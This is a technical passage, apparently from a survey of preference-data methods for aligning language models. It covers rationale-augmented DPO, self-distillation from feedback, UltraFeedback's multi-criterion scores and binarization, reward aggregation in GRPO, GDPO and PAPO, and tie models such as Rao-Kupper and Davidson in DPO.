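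No term in this formula connects the reason directly to the probability of either answer. The two parts affect each other only because they train the same weights. Learning to explain that B is wrong about the lift may make the model less likely to repeat the mistake, but the loss doesn't require it.

Even so, the rationales helped. Just and colleagues took 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write the rationales for its own training. GPT-4o judged the answers. On Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the fine-tuned starting model 60% of the time, while training with rationales needed 3,000. With more data, the rationale-trained model's win rate against the starting model passed 66%. It also beat the DPO model more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

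Training with rationales also made answers much shorter. On Orca prompts, the DPO model's answers were more than five times as long as the rationale-trained model's. The chosen answers in Orca are shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the DPO model's long answers don't simply reflect a preference for length in the data. The rationales may have encouraged shorter answers, since the more general ones often praised clarity, conciseness and directness. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.9% exact match without rationales to 35.7% with them on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

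The content of the rationales clearly mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each pair had a rationale written for a different pair, the model trained on them won fewer than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original rationales. A model trained on rationales with the opposite meaning won 10%. A model that loses almost every comparison has probably learned something harmful, so training on bad rationales may well be worse than training on none.

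### Self-distillation from feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to find the faulty part of an answer. Its method, SDPO, is unrelated to the SDPO in the section on conversations, which trains on stretches of dialogue. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n."

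SDPO runs the same model over the same answer again, this time with the feedback in the prompt. The model doesn't write anything new. The program only calculates how likely each token would have been if the model had known about the feedback, and then trains the ordinary model to match:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

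Here $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The program holds the second set of probabilities fixed, so the model moves toward its informed version rather than the reverse.

Suppose the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9, and the feedback lowers this to 0.1. The token's advantage is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. If the probability of a closing bracket in the same place rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its advantage is about +2.2. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. GRPO would give every token of the failed answer the same negative advantage.

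Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when they averaged its advantages over each answer, giving every token the same one. The feedback was therefore useful even when it wasn't used to locate the mistake.

The feedback behind that result combined error messages from the tests with correct solutions that the model had found in other attempts. Accuracy reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with solutions alone, and 48.3% with both, all after somewhat less training than in the main comparison.

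The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO beat GRPO by more on larger models but did worse on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The feedback came from programs, which report errors consistently. But if a person wrongly insisted that the Colosseum has no lift, a model that accepted the comment would train itself to repeat the error.

A related method, SDFT, shows the informed version of the model an expert's demonstration instead of criticism. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) used it to teach one model three skills one after another without losing the earlier ones. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the informed model as the complete target, not just as a direction for the update. Moving only part of the way toward that target would be safer when the added text is unreliable.

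*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies SDPO to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as the feedback, so nobody has to hire annotators. This works well for a complaint such as "that's too long". It is riskier when the message contains new facts. In the guess-first Rome conversation, the user replies that the father uses a wheelchair. Given that reply, the informed model would favor a step-free plan. Training would then make step-free plans more likely for users who never mentioned a wheelchair. It wouldn't reward asking about one, because the answer is already in the informed model's prompt.

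### What TRL stores

TRL has trainers for both SDFT and SDPO. In Hugging Face's example for SDFT, a record has a prompt and one extra piece of text:

```
{"prompt": [...], "privileged_context": "Example answer: 4."}
```

The privileged context is what only the informed version of the model reads. The privileged context column is optional for SDPO, and the trainer uses it only if the developer turns on a setting for environment feedback, according to Hugging Face's *SDPO Trainer*. Neither format has a chosen or a rejected answer. Hugging Face still classes both trainers as experimental in version 1.13.0, although its *TRL v1.0* (2026) names them as candidates for the stable set.

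This column accepts any text, so it could hold an annotator's comment. But a dataset stores one fixed text per prompt, while SDPO generates new answers throughout training. "B is wrong about the lift" makes little sense as feedback on a new answer that gets the lift right. The column is better suited to information that applies to every answer, such as a hint or a solution. In *SDPO with large-model hints*, a public recipe for the trainer, a large model writes a short worked solution to each problem, and a smaller model learns from it. To use comments on the new answers, a developer would need a person or another model to write them during training.

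### Whether people's stated reasons are their real ones

Written reasons are less useful if people make them up afterwards. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. An annotator who disliked response B's flattery might likewise write that B was "unclear", because that sounds like a better reason.

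The usual procedures do little to prevent people and models from writing reasons to fit a verdict already reached. Annotators for HelpSteer3 had to begin their feedback by saying how helpful the response was, before giving their reasons. Just and colleagues told the model which answer had won before it wrote the rationale.

A reason invented after the choice can still be useful for training. If the annotator checks B again and finds that it is wrong about the lift, the comment is true and helps a developer who wants accurate answers, even if the flattery decided the choice. But it is a worse guide to what that annotator will choose next time, so a developer who wants to predict people's choices needs the reasons that actually decided them.

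Developers can at least check that a reason fits the choice. *RationalRewards* (2026) started from 80,000 image preference judgments that had no explanations, and had a model write one for each. About 72% of the explanations predicted the recorded preference in a test, and the rest failed even though the model had been given that preference when it wrote them. Passing shows that an explanation is consistent with the choice, but several different explanations could pass for the same pair.

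Model-written reasons also tend toward stock phrases. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared critiques from a reward model trained only on labels with critiques from one also trained on human critiques. The label-only model more often wrote "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the model trained on human critiques more often wrote "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated". The latter also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with the label-only model's 1,633. A direct test suggests human text has a smaller advantage. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a small set of human critiques made a reward model only slightly more accurate than critiques from GPT-4 Turbo did.

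### The cost of writing

Annotators have to read both answers anyway, so explaining their choice mainly adds writing time. In HelpSteer3, three to five annotators per task each wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on data and human evaluation for about 6,400 posts, or roughly $6 per post. That covered a comparison, a comment, an ideal summary written by the annotator and the later evaluations, so the comment alone cost less.

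Quality control adds to the cost. Some of the people who edited answers for HelpSteer3 ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed, so NVIDIA had to get those tasks redone. It kept the bad edits as rejected examples for training the editing model.

Developers can reduce the cost by asking for reasons on only some pairs. In *EnGRICH*, one pair in five had a human critique. Li and colleagues kept the number of preference pairs at 60,000, and results improved steadily as they raised the number of critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. The experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on extra comparisons would have helped more.

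## Judgments on several criteria

An annotator can also score each answer on a fixed list of criteria. Scores are less detailed than a written reason, but a program can average them, compare them across thousands of answers and weight them differently for different purposes. UltraFeedback, the public dataset mentioned earlier, contains such scores, but the version that many developers train on leaves them out.

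### From sixteen scores to one label

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) collected 63,967 prompts. Four models, drawn at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, each wrote an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. Truthfulness here means agreeing with the facts, while honesty means admitting what the model doesn't know. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. Each prompt therefore has 16 criterion scores, 16 reasons, four critiques and four overall scores.

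Hugging Face used this data to train Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) kept the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring answer, to make the data more varied and the training task harder. DPO then trained on the two answers and a label showing which was chosen, without any of the 16 scores.

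Sources differ on which score decided the verdict. Tunstall and colleagues write of the "highest mean score", which sounds like an average over the four criteria, but *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) says the binarized dataset uses the overall score. The second description is almost certainly right, because the company Argilla found a fault in the overall scores by looking at Zephyr's chosen answers.

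According to dvilasuero's notes on Hugging Face about Notus, Argilla's own model, Argilla's staff sorted the chosen answers by score and saw that some of the top ones were poor. GPT-4's critiques of these answers were very negative, yet the recorded score was usually 10, the maximum. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and meanwhile rebuilt the dataset using the average of the criterion scores, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases.

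The fault can explain only a small part of that change, because 2,000 examples can affect at most about 3% of the prompts. The rest must come from differences between GPT-4's overall score and the average of its four narrower scores, including ties. Ties are common when every score is a whole number from 1 to 5. So for about half of the prompts, the "best" answer depended on which of GPT-4's scores a developer used.

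Notus did better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, but dvilasuero left open whether average ratings would still work better than overall scores once the faulty scores were fixed. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on criterion averages and another on overall scores, adding other public data to each. The first matched human choices 71.0% of the time across four datasets, and the second 69.9%. GPT-4 had seen all four answers side by side only when it scored the criteria, which may explain the small gain.

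A model can learn a lot from binarized labels. Zephyr, which was trained on them, was a good model for its time. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times as large, scored 6.86.

### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose a user asks whether someone in a wheelchair can visit the upper levels of the Colosseum tomorrow. Answer A gives a complete plan and says the lift will be running. Answer B gives a shorter plan and says that there is a lift, but that the assistant can't check whether it will be working.

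| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

If helpfulness has weight $w$ and honesty $1-w$, A scores $3+2w$ and B scores $5-w$. A wins when $w$ is above two thirds, and B wins when it is below. The preference pair records the winner but neither the scores nor the weight.

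With equal weights, B becomes the chosen answer. Training a simple reward model that adds up weighted helpfulness and honesty on this pair would raise its weight on honesty by two units and lower its weight on helpfulness by one, because B was the less helpful answer. On its own, the pair trains the model to treat helpfulness as slightly bad, even though whoever set the weights valued the two criteria equally.

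If every label weighted the criteria in the same way, a reward model trained on a large and varied dataset could roughly approximate that weighting. But a developer who wanted to give honesty more weight couldn't relabel the dataset without the original scores on each criterion.

People also find good and bad qualities in the same answer. Ali and colleagues had participants rate each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Of the answers rated emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic and 33.5% stereotypically biased. These figures would probably be lower for an ordinary assistant, because the answers came from a model without safety filtering and many of the prompts were designed to provoke bad behavior.

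A reply might comfort a woman who missed a promotion and then add that women are too emotional to lead. DPO trains on the whole reply, so it makes both the comfort and the stereotype more likely if an annotator chooses the reply over a colder one, and less likely if the annotator rejects it. With two separate ratings, the annotator could mark the comfort as good and the stereotype as bad.

### Do UltraFeedback's labels favor helpfulness over safety?

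*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tests what the binarized labels reward by re-scoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three automatic scorers. Two are general-purpose reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained without UltraFeedback, agreed with the label on 73.0% of the pairs, and ArmoRM agreed on 74.6%. The third scorer, which judges only safety, agreed on 45.2%.

The second and third scorers are both parts of ArmoRM. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), this model predicts 19 separate scores for an answer, and a further network uses the prompt to determine how to combine them. The combined score gave the 74.6%, and the safety score alone gave the 45.2%.

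Agreement of about 74% is high for this dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that another independent reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's orderings, while people agreed with only 59% to 68%. The labels therefore reflect something that general-purpose reward models also measure, and it isn't the same as safety. The gap of almost 30 points on 500 pairs is far too large to be due to chance.

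It is much less clear whether the labels tend to favor less safe responses. They agree with the safety score on 226 of 500 pairs (45.2%), while random guessing would average 250. Random guessing would also land at least this far from 250 about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from roughly 41% to just under 50%, so the labels could be almost unrelated to the safety score.

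Even if a safety scorer's rate of agreement with the preference labels really differs from 50%, the difference could have several causes. Most prompts in a general dataset have little to do with safety, and a safety scorer has no useful basis for choosing between two recipes. If it chose at random on 90% of the pairs and disagreed with the label on the other 10%, it would agree 45% of the time. A slight bias toward short answers across all the pairs could produce the same figure. Checking only the pairs where one answer is plainly more dangerous would distinguish these explanations.

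Training results don't suggest a strong bias against safety. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, trained models with ordinary DPO on binarized UltraFeedback and used two tests to check how often the models gave the more harmless of two answers a higher probability. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on both tests, from 32.8% to 39.7% and from 41.2% to 43.1%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on one, from 41.4% to 48.6%, but got worse on the other, from 50.4% to 45.7%.

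*Helpful or Safe?* attributes the disagreement to binarization, the step that collapses the four criteria into one verdict. But safety isn't one of UltraFeedback's four criteria, so a developer who kept all 16 scores would still have no safety judgment to train on. Tunstall and colleagues also said that they aimed at helpfulness and didn't consider safety. The problem starts with the questions GPT-4 had to answer, and binarization only adds to it.

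### Scoring criteria separately

The simplest remedy is to train on the scores themselves. *CleanRM* (2026) describes HelpSteer, an early NVIDIA dataset, as about 37,000 single answers with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict all five by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2\Big]$$

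where $s_k$ is the annotator's score on criterion $k$ and $r_k$ is the model's prediction. Like single-answer labels, these scores also show the model whether an answer is good in itself. The developer can choose the weights after training and change them without collecting new data.

Even when a dataset has several scores, researchers may not use them all. The noisy-feedback experiments in *CleanRM* use only HelpSteer's helpfulness score, not the other four. Scores also help little if they are unreliable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that comparing ratings with preferences may be meaningless when the data is poor, and cites an earlier test in which a model trained on UltraFeedback did hardly better than chance on difficult chat comparisons.

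Developers can also train a separate reward model for each criterion. Fine-Grained RLHF, a method from 2023, uses different reward models for irrelevant text, factual errors and missing information. The first two score short stretches of an answer, so a false sentence can lose reward without lowering the reward for the correct sentences around it. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) mentions another earlier method, Safe RLHF, which has one model for helpfulness and another for harm. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, so very helpful answers can't simply make up for dangerous ones.

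Fixed criteria suit some prompts better than others. "Coherence" matters in an essay, while the Rome itinerary needs a step-free route. A rubric can list different criteria for each prompt. A judge, usually a language model, marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer meets:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets item $k$ and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the Rome trip might give 5 points for a step-free route, 2 for a lunch stop, 2 for fitting into one day and 1 for a polite tone. A plan that lacked only the lunch stop would score 0.8, and a plan whose only fault was one staircase would score 0.5. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no single correct answer.

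A rubric covers only the criteria its author thought of. If it omits opening hours, a plan that sends the family to a closed museum can still earn full marks. The final reward also leaves out some of the detail in the judge's assessment. A plan without lunch and a plan that takes two days would both earn 0.8, so training would treat them the same.

### DPO with more than one objective

Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, keeps pairs for one criterion and adds numerical scores for the others. Suppose a dataset has pairs labeled only for honesty, plus a helpfulness score for every answer. The developer wants the model's implicit score $s_\theta$ to equal $w_1$ times honesty plus $w_2$ times helpfulness. Writing $\Delta$ for the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's, the honesty gap must then be $(\Delta s_\theta - w_2 \Delta r_{\text{help}})/w_1$. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry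 loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta s_\theta - w_2\,\Delta r_{\text{help}}}{w_1}\right)\right]$$

In the Colosseum example, the more honest answer is one point less helpful. With equal weights of one half, the term inside $\sigma$ starts at 1. If the more honest answer were one point *more* helpful, the term would start at −1, and training would push the two answers apart almost three times as hard. Ordinary DPO would push equally hard in both cases.

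Kim and Lee compared several methods on UltraFeedback. Their method, MAPES, assigns each pair to the criterion on which the two answers differ most. It trains a small add-on to the model for each of the four criteria, merges the add-ons, and finishes with another round of training. "Averaged add-ons" in the table is a plain average of the same four add-ons, without the final round. The figures are averages over five benchmarks of instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness.

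| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| DPO | 38.1 | 42.3 | 39.3 | 42.9 |
| MODPO | 39.0 | 42.7 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Averaged add-ons | 39.2 | 46.4 | 40.2 | 44.5 |
| MAPES | 43.4 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 46.2 |

MODPO beat ordinary DPO by less than a point on three models and lost by almost two on the fourth, so merely including the other criteria in the loss did little here. MAPES beat DPO by three to seven points, with most of the gain in honesty and truthfulness and mixed results on instruction-following. UltraFeedback shares prompts with TruthfulQA, one of the five benchmarks, and this overlap may inflate the scores of every trained model in the table.

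Kim and Lee see separate training for each criterion as the way to avoid conflicts between criteria. Their tests suggest that the scores mattered at least as much as the separate training. When they trained a single add-on on the same selected pairs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 46.0, more than half the way from DPO to MAPES. When they assigned pairs to criteria at random, the model reached 45.3.

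They also measured whether the four criteria conflict. For each criterion, they calculated the change to the model's weights that would most favor the better answer, then compared the directions of these changes. A similarity of 1 would mean identical directions and −1 opposite ones. The similarity averaged 0.51 and was positive for every pair of criteria, so some small changes to the weights would improve all four at once. A multi-objective method has less to gain when criteria overlap this much. Helpfulness and safety might conflict more, but UltraFeedback's scores can't be used to test this.

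### Adding up rewards too early

Because GRPO needs one number per answer, developers with several criteria usually add the rewards first and normalize the total within the group.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed how this loses information. GDPO, their alternative, normalizes the rewards for each criterion separately and then adds up the results:

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{standard deviation}_k}$$

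A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of criteria. Suppose GRPO compares two answers, and an answer earns 1 for being accurate and 1 for being brief. The advantages before that final step are:

| Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, long | Wrong, long | 1 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
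| Accurate, brief | Wrong, long | 2 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +2 and −2 |
| Accurate, long | Wrong, brief | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives an answer that is better on both accuracy and brevity the same advantage as one that is better on accuracy alone. GDPO gives the first answer twice the advantage of the second. In the last row, both methods give an accurate answer and a wrong one the same advantage, because the wrong answer's brevity exactly offsets its error.

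Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO can keep a training signal when all the answers in a group have the same total score. In their example, two of three answers meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. But under their formula, each answer's advantages for the two criteria add up to zero. This happens whenever two equally weighted criteria give every answer in a group the same total.

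Summing first causes another problem when rewards have different ranges. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that turns sheet music into programs, points out that the reward with the largest spread can dominate the total. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while the formatting reward was either 0 or 1.

That experiment trained small Qwen models to call software tools. After GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy and used the right format 76.3% of the time. After GDPO, the figures were 32.8% and 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less, by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. Another possible fix is to keep GRPO's sum but stop dividing by the standard deviation. This would separate the first two rows of the table, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained that way never produced the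 right format.

Liu and colleagues also rewarded models for solving math problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult math competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 29.8% of problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and to 6.5% with GDPO. GDPO made the answers far shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. On some other tests with larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate.

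DPO may still be the better choice for some multi-criteria data. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, and report that DPO outperformed GRPO by about eight times on toxicity and three times on emotional awareness. GRPO relied on rewards they had assigned by hand to each verbal rating, so different reward values might have narrowed the gap.

### Someone still has to set the priorities

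A skeptic could say that all these methods only postpone a choice between criteria that people make immediately when they pick the better of two answers. A model can give only one answer to the question about the Colosseum, so if the most helpful answer isn't the most honest one, the choice still has to be made. A plain average settles it by treating all criteria as equally important. GDPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to a criterion that few answers in the group meet, whether or not anyone thinks it matters more.

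The skeptic is right that the criteria have to be weighted somehow, but it matters who chooses the weights and whether they can change them. For Zephyr, the weighting was implicit in GPT-4's overall score, and nobody wrote it down. A developer who has a separate score for each criterion can state the weights, let others criticize them and try different ones.

Setting a criterion's weight doesn't always have the intended effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, a 7-billion-parameter model kept its answers almost as short as before, because shortening an answer is much easier than solving a hard problem. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked better. Accuracy on AIME after GDPO training rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model had scored before training, but the share of answers exceeding the length limit also rose,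 from 0.2% to 12.3%.

This rule ignores brevity among wrong answers, even though a short wrong answer wastes less of the reader's time than a long one. Yuan and colleagues designed PAPO to keep that information without letting it outweigh correctness. Suppose a group has five answers: one correct but long, one wrong but short, and three wrong and long. After separate normalization, the short answer has an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and +2 for brevity. Even if brevity has half the weight of correctness, the sum is $-0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 = +0.5$, so training makes a wrong answer more likely.

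When the two advantages have opposite signs, PAPO shrinks the main one instead of adding the other:

$$A = A_{\text{main}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{other}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the secondary criterion. The bracket is always positive, so the sign can't flip. The brief answer now gets about −0.02, which is still better than the −0.75 of the long wrong answers. PAPO then centers the advantages within the group, and in this example that raises the brief answer to about +0.09. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that centering can change signs, and prove only that a wrong answer never ranks above a correct one. They report that PAPO consistently gave the best results on the main criterion in their experiments. A developer still has to name the main criterion, which is easy for a math problem and much harder when a kind answer and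 a frank one conflict.

Some methods postpone weighting the criteria until someone uses the model. Kim and Lee put the name of a criterion and a target score from 1 to 5 into the instructions during training, so a user could later ask for more honesty or more helpfulness. They caution that this doesn't guarantee fine control over the trade-off. Most users would also never change such a setting, so they would get the developer's default weighting.

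## Ties, rejection of both answers and refusal to choose

An annotator who must pick one of two answers will do so even without a preference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from the Anthropic HH dataset in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. In the chosen reply, the assistant asks what kind of running interests the user, and in the rejected reply it asks what kind of program the user wants. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two replies almost the same score on average, but the dataset records this pair the same way it records a clear preference.

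A forced choice can hide at least four different situations. Suppose the annotator is comparing answers about the trip to Rome.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | Both are right about the lift at the Colosseum |
| Both answers are unacceptable | Both are wrong about the lift |
| The annotator can't judge | The answers disagree about when the lift runs, and the annotator can't check |
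| The annotator's own values conflict | The father wants to travel against his doctor's advice. One answer helps him plan, and the other urges him to stay at home |

In each of the four situations, an annotator might prefer to abstain from naming a better answer. But a single tie label, like the one in Tinker, would merge the situations again, even though they require different training.

### Two models of ties

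The Bradley-Terry formula leaves no room for ties, because the chances that each answer wins add up to one. Statisticians published two extensions long before language models existed: Rao and Kupper's in 1967 and Davidson's in 1970. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both into DPO. In the Rao-Kupper model, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the scores of the two answers,

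$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \nu e^{r_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}{(e^{r_1}+\nu e^{r_2})(e^{r_2}+\nu e^{r_1})}$$

and in the Davidson model,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}$$

The number $\nu$ determines how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set it to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that in both, two equally good answers tie half the time. The table gives the resulting chances, in percent, that the first answer wins, ties or loses.

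| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / – / 50 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 0.8 | 69 / – / 31 | 43 / 44 / 13 | 36 / 48 / 16 |
| 3 | 95 / – / 5 | 87 / 11 / 2 | 67 / 30 / 3 |

Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences and declare a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold. Davidson wanted to keep the Bradley-Terry odds of winning versus losing. With a gap of 0.8, the better answer is 2.2 times as likely to win as to lose under both Bradley-Terry and Davidson, but 3.3 times under Rao-Kupper.

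### What a tie does to the scores

A developer whose software has no tie model can discard each tie or store it as two preference pairs with opposite labels. Let $d$ be the gap between the two answers' implicit scores. The two opposite pairs have a combined loss of

$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

with slope $\sigma(d) - \sigma(-d)$. The slope has the same sign as $d$ and is zero only when $d$ is zero, so training pulls the gap toward zero from either side. A discarded tie adds nothing to the loss. Its slope is zero whatever the gap, and updates from other records can push the gap anywhere.

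A gap of zero means that the model's odds of writing one answer rather than the other are the same as the reference model's, so it may still write one more often.

The Rao-Kupper loss for a tie turns out to be almost the same thing. Apart from a constant, it is

$$-\log\sigma(d - \log\nu) - \log\sigma(-d - \log\nu)$$

This is the loss for two opposite pairs with a margin of $\log\nu$, which is about 1.1 when $\nu$ is 3. A clear preference gets the same margin. A developer could therefore fit the Rao-Kupper model by storing each tie as two opposite pairs, setting every margin to 1.1, and using any trainer that subtracts a margin from the score gap.

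Suppose two answers have implicit scores of 0.5 and −0.3, so the gap is again 0.8. The table shows how strongly each kind of record pushes the two scores up or down.

| Record | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair, first answer chosen | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Preference pair, second answer chosen | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Tie, discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, as two opposite pairs | −0.38 | +0.38 |
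| Tie, Rao-Kupper | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Tie, Davidson | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Both answers labeled "false", with KTO | −0.24 | −0.24 |

In every row except the last, which uses a method described below, the two pushes add up to zero. These losses depend only on the gap, so both answers could become a hundred times more likely without changing the losses. A tie, however it is recorded, can't show that both answers are bad. If both answers are wrong about the lift and the annotator reports a tie, training pushes up the score of the second answer.

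A tie is also the wrong record for an annotator who can't judge, because training treats it as evidence that the differences between the answers don't matter. In the simple reward model from the section on written reasons, which adds up weights for accuracy, brevity and lack of flattery, the rewards of two accurate answers of different lengths differ by the weight on brevity. If an annotator calls them a tie, training pulls that weight toward zero. That helps if length doesn't matter. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* recommends adding ties to the data for this purpose, either as two opposite pairs or with a random winner. It includes a proof that this reduces the weight on irrelevant features, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

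But suppose one answer is accurate, the other isn't, and the annotator reports a tie because they can't check the lift's opening hours. The gap is now the weight on accuracy, and training pulls that weight toward zero. It would be better to discard this judgment or send the pair to someone who knows the answer.

### Experiments with ties

Discarding ties is common. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers used DPO only on pairs where annotators had marked the chosen answer as better or significantly better. To test the effect of keeping ties, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair, so they treated the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tie as the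 chosen one.

Adding ties to ordinary DPO made translations worse at nearly every level of drift from the reference model. When DPO used either tie model, adding ties left translations about as good as training on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the reference model. A summarization experiment had similar results.

The table gives the average gap in implicit scores on new Chinese-to-English translations, plus or minus one standard deviation.

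| Training | Clear pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties discarded | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties included | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

In the first row, the unconstrained gaps on ties averaged close to zero, but individual gaps were often larger than 10 in one direction or the other. A model trained only on clear pairs was therefore often almost certain which of two nearly equal translations was better. Training with ties made such large gaps much rarer.

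In the conference version of the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report better results than DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's presentation of the paper, the math ties were random pairs of solutions to problems that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts, so they were always ties between good answers. In one of the translation experiments, a tie was a pair of translations that quality metrics ranked in different orders, which is closer to a conflict between criteria.

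Liu and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training underestimates every gap between scores if people follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin whenever they have to break a tie. With $\nu$ at 3, a true gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.61 and a gap of 3 shrinks to 2.54. The better answer still gets the higher score, so the error doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know which answer is better. It matters more in reinforcement learning, which weighs the size of the reward against the penalty for drift.

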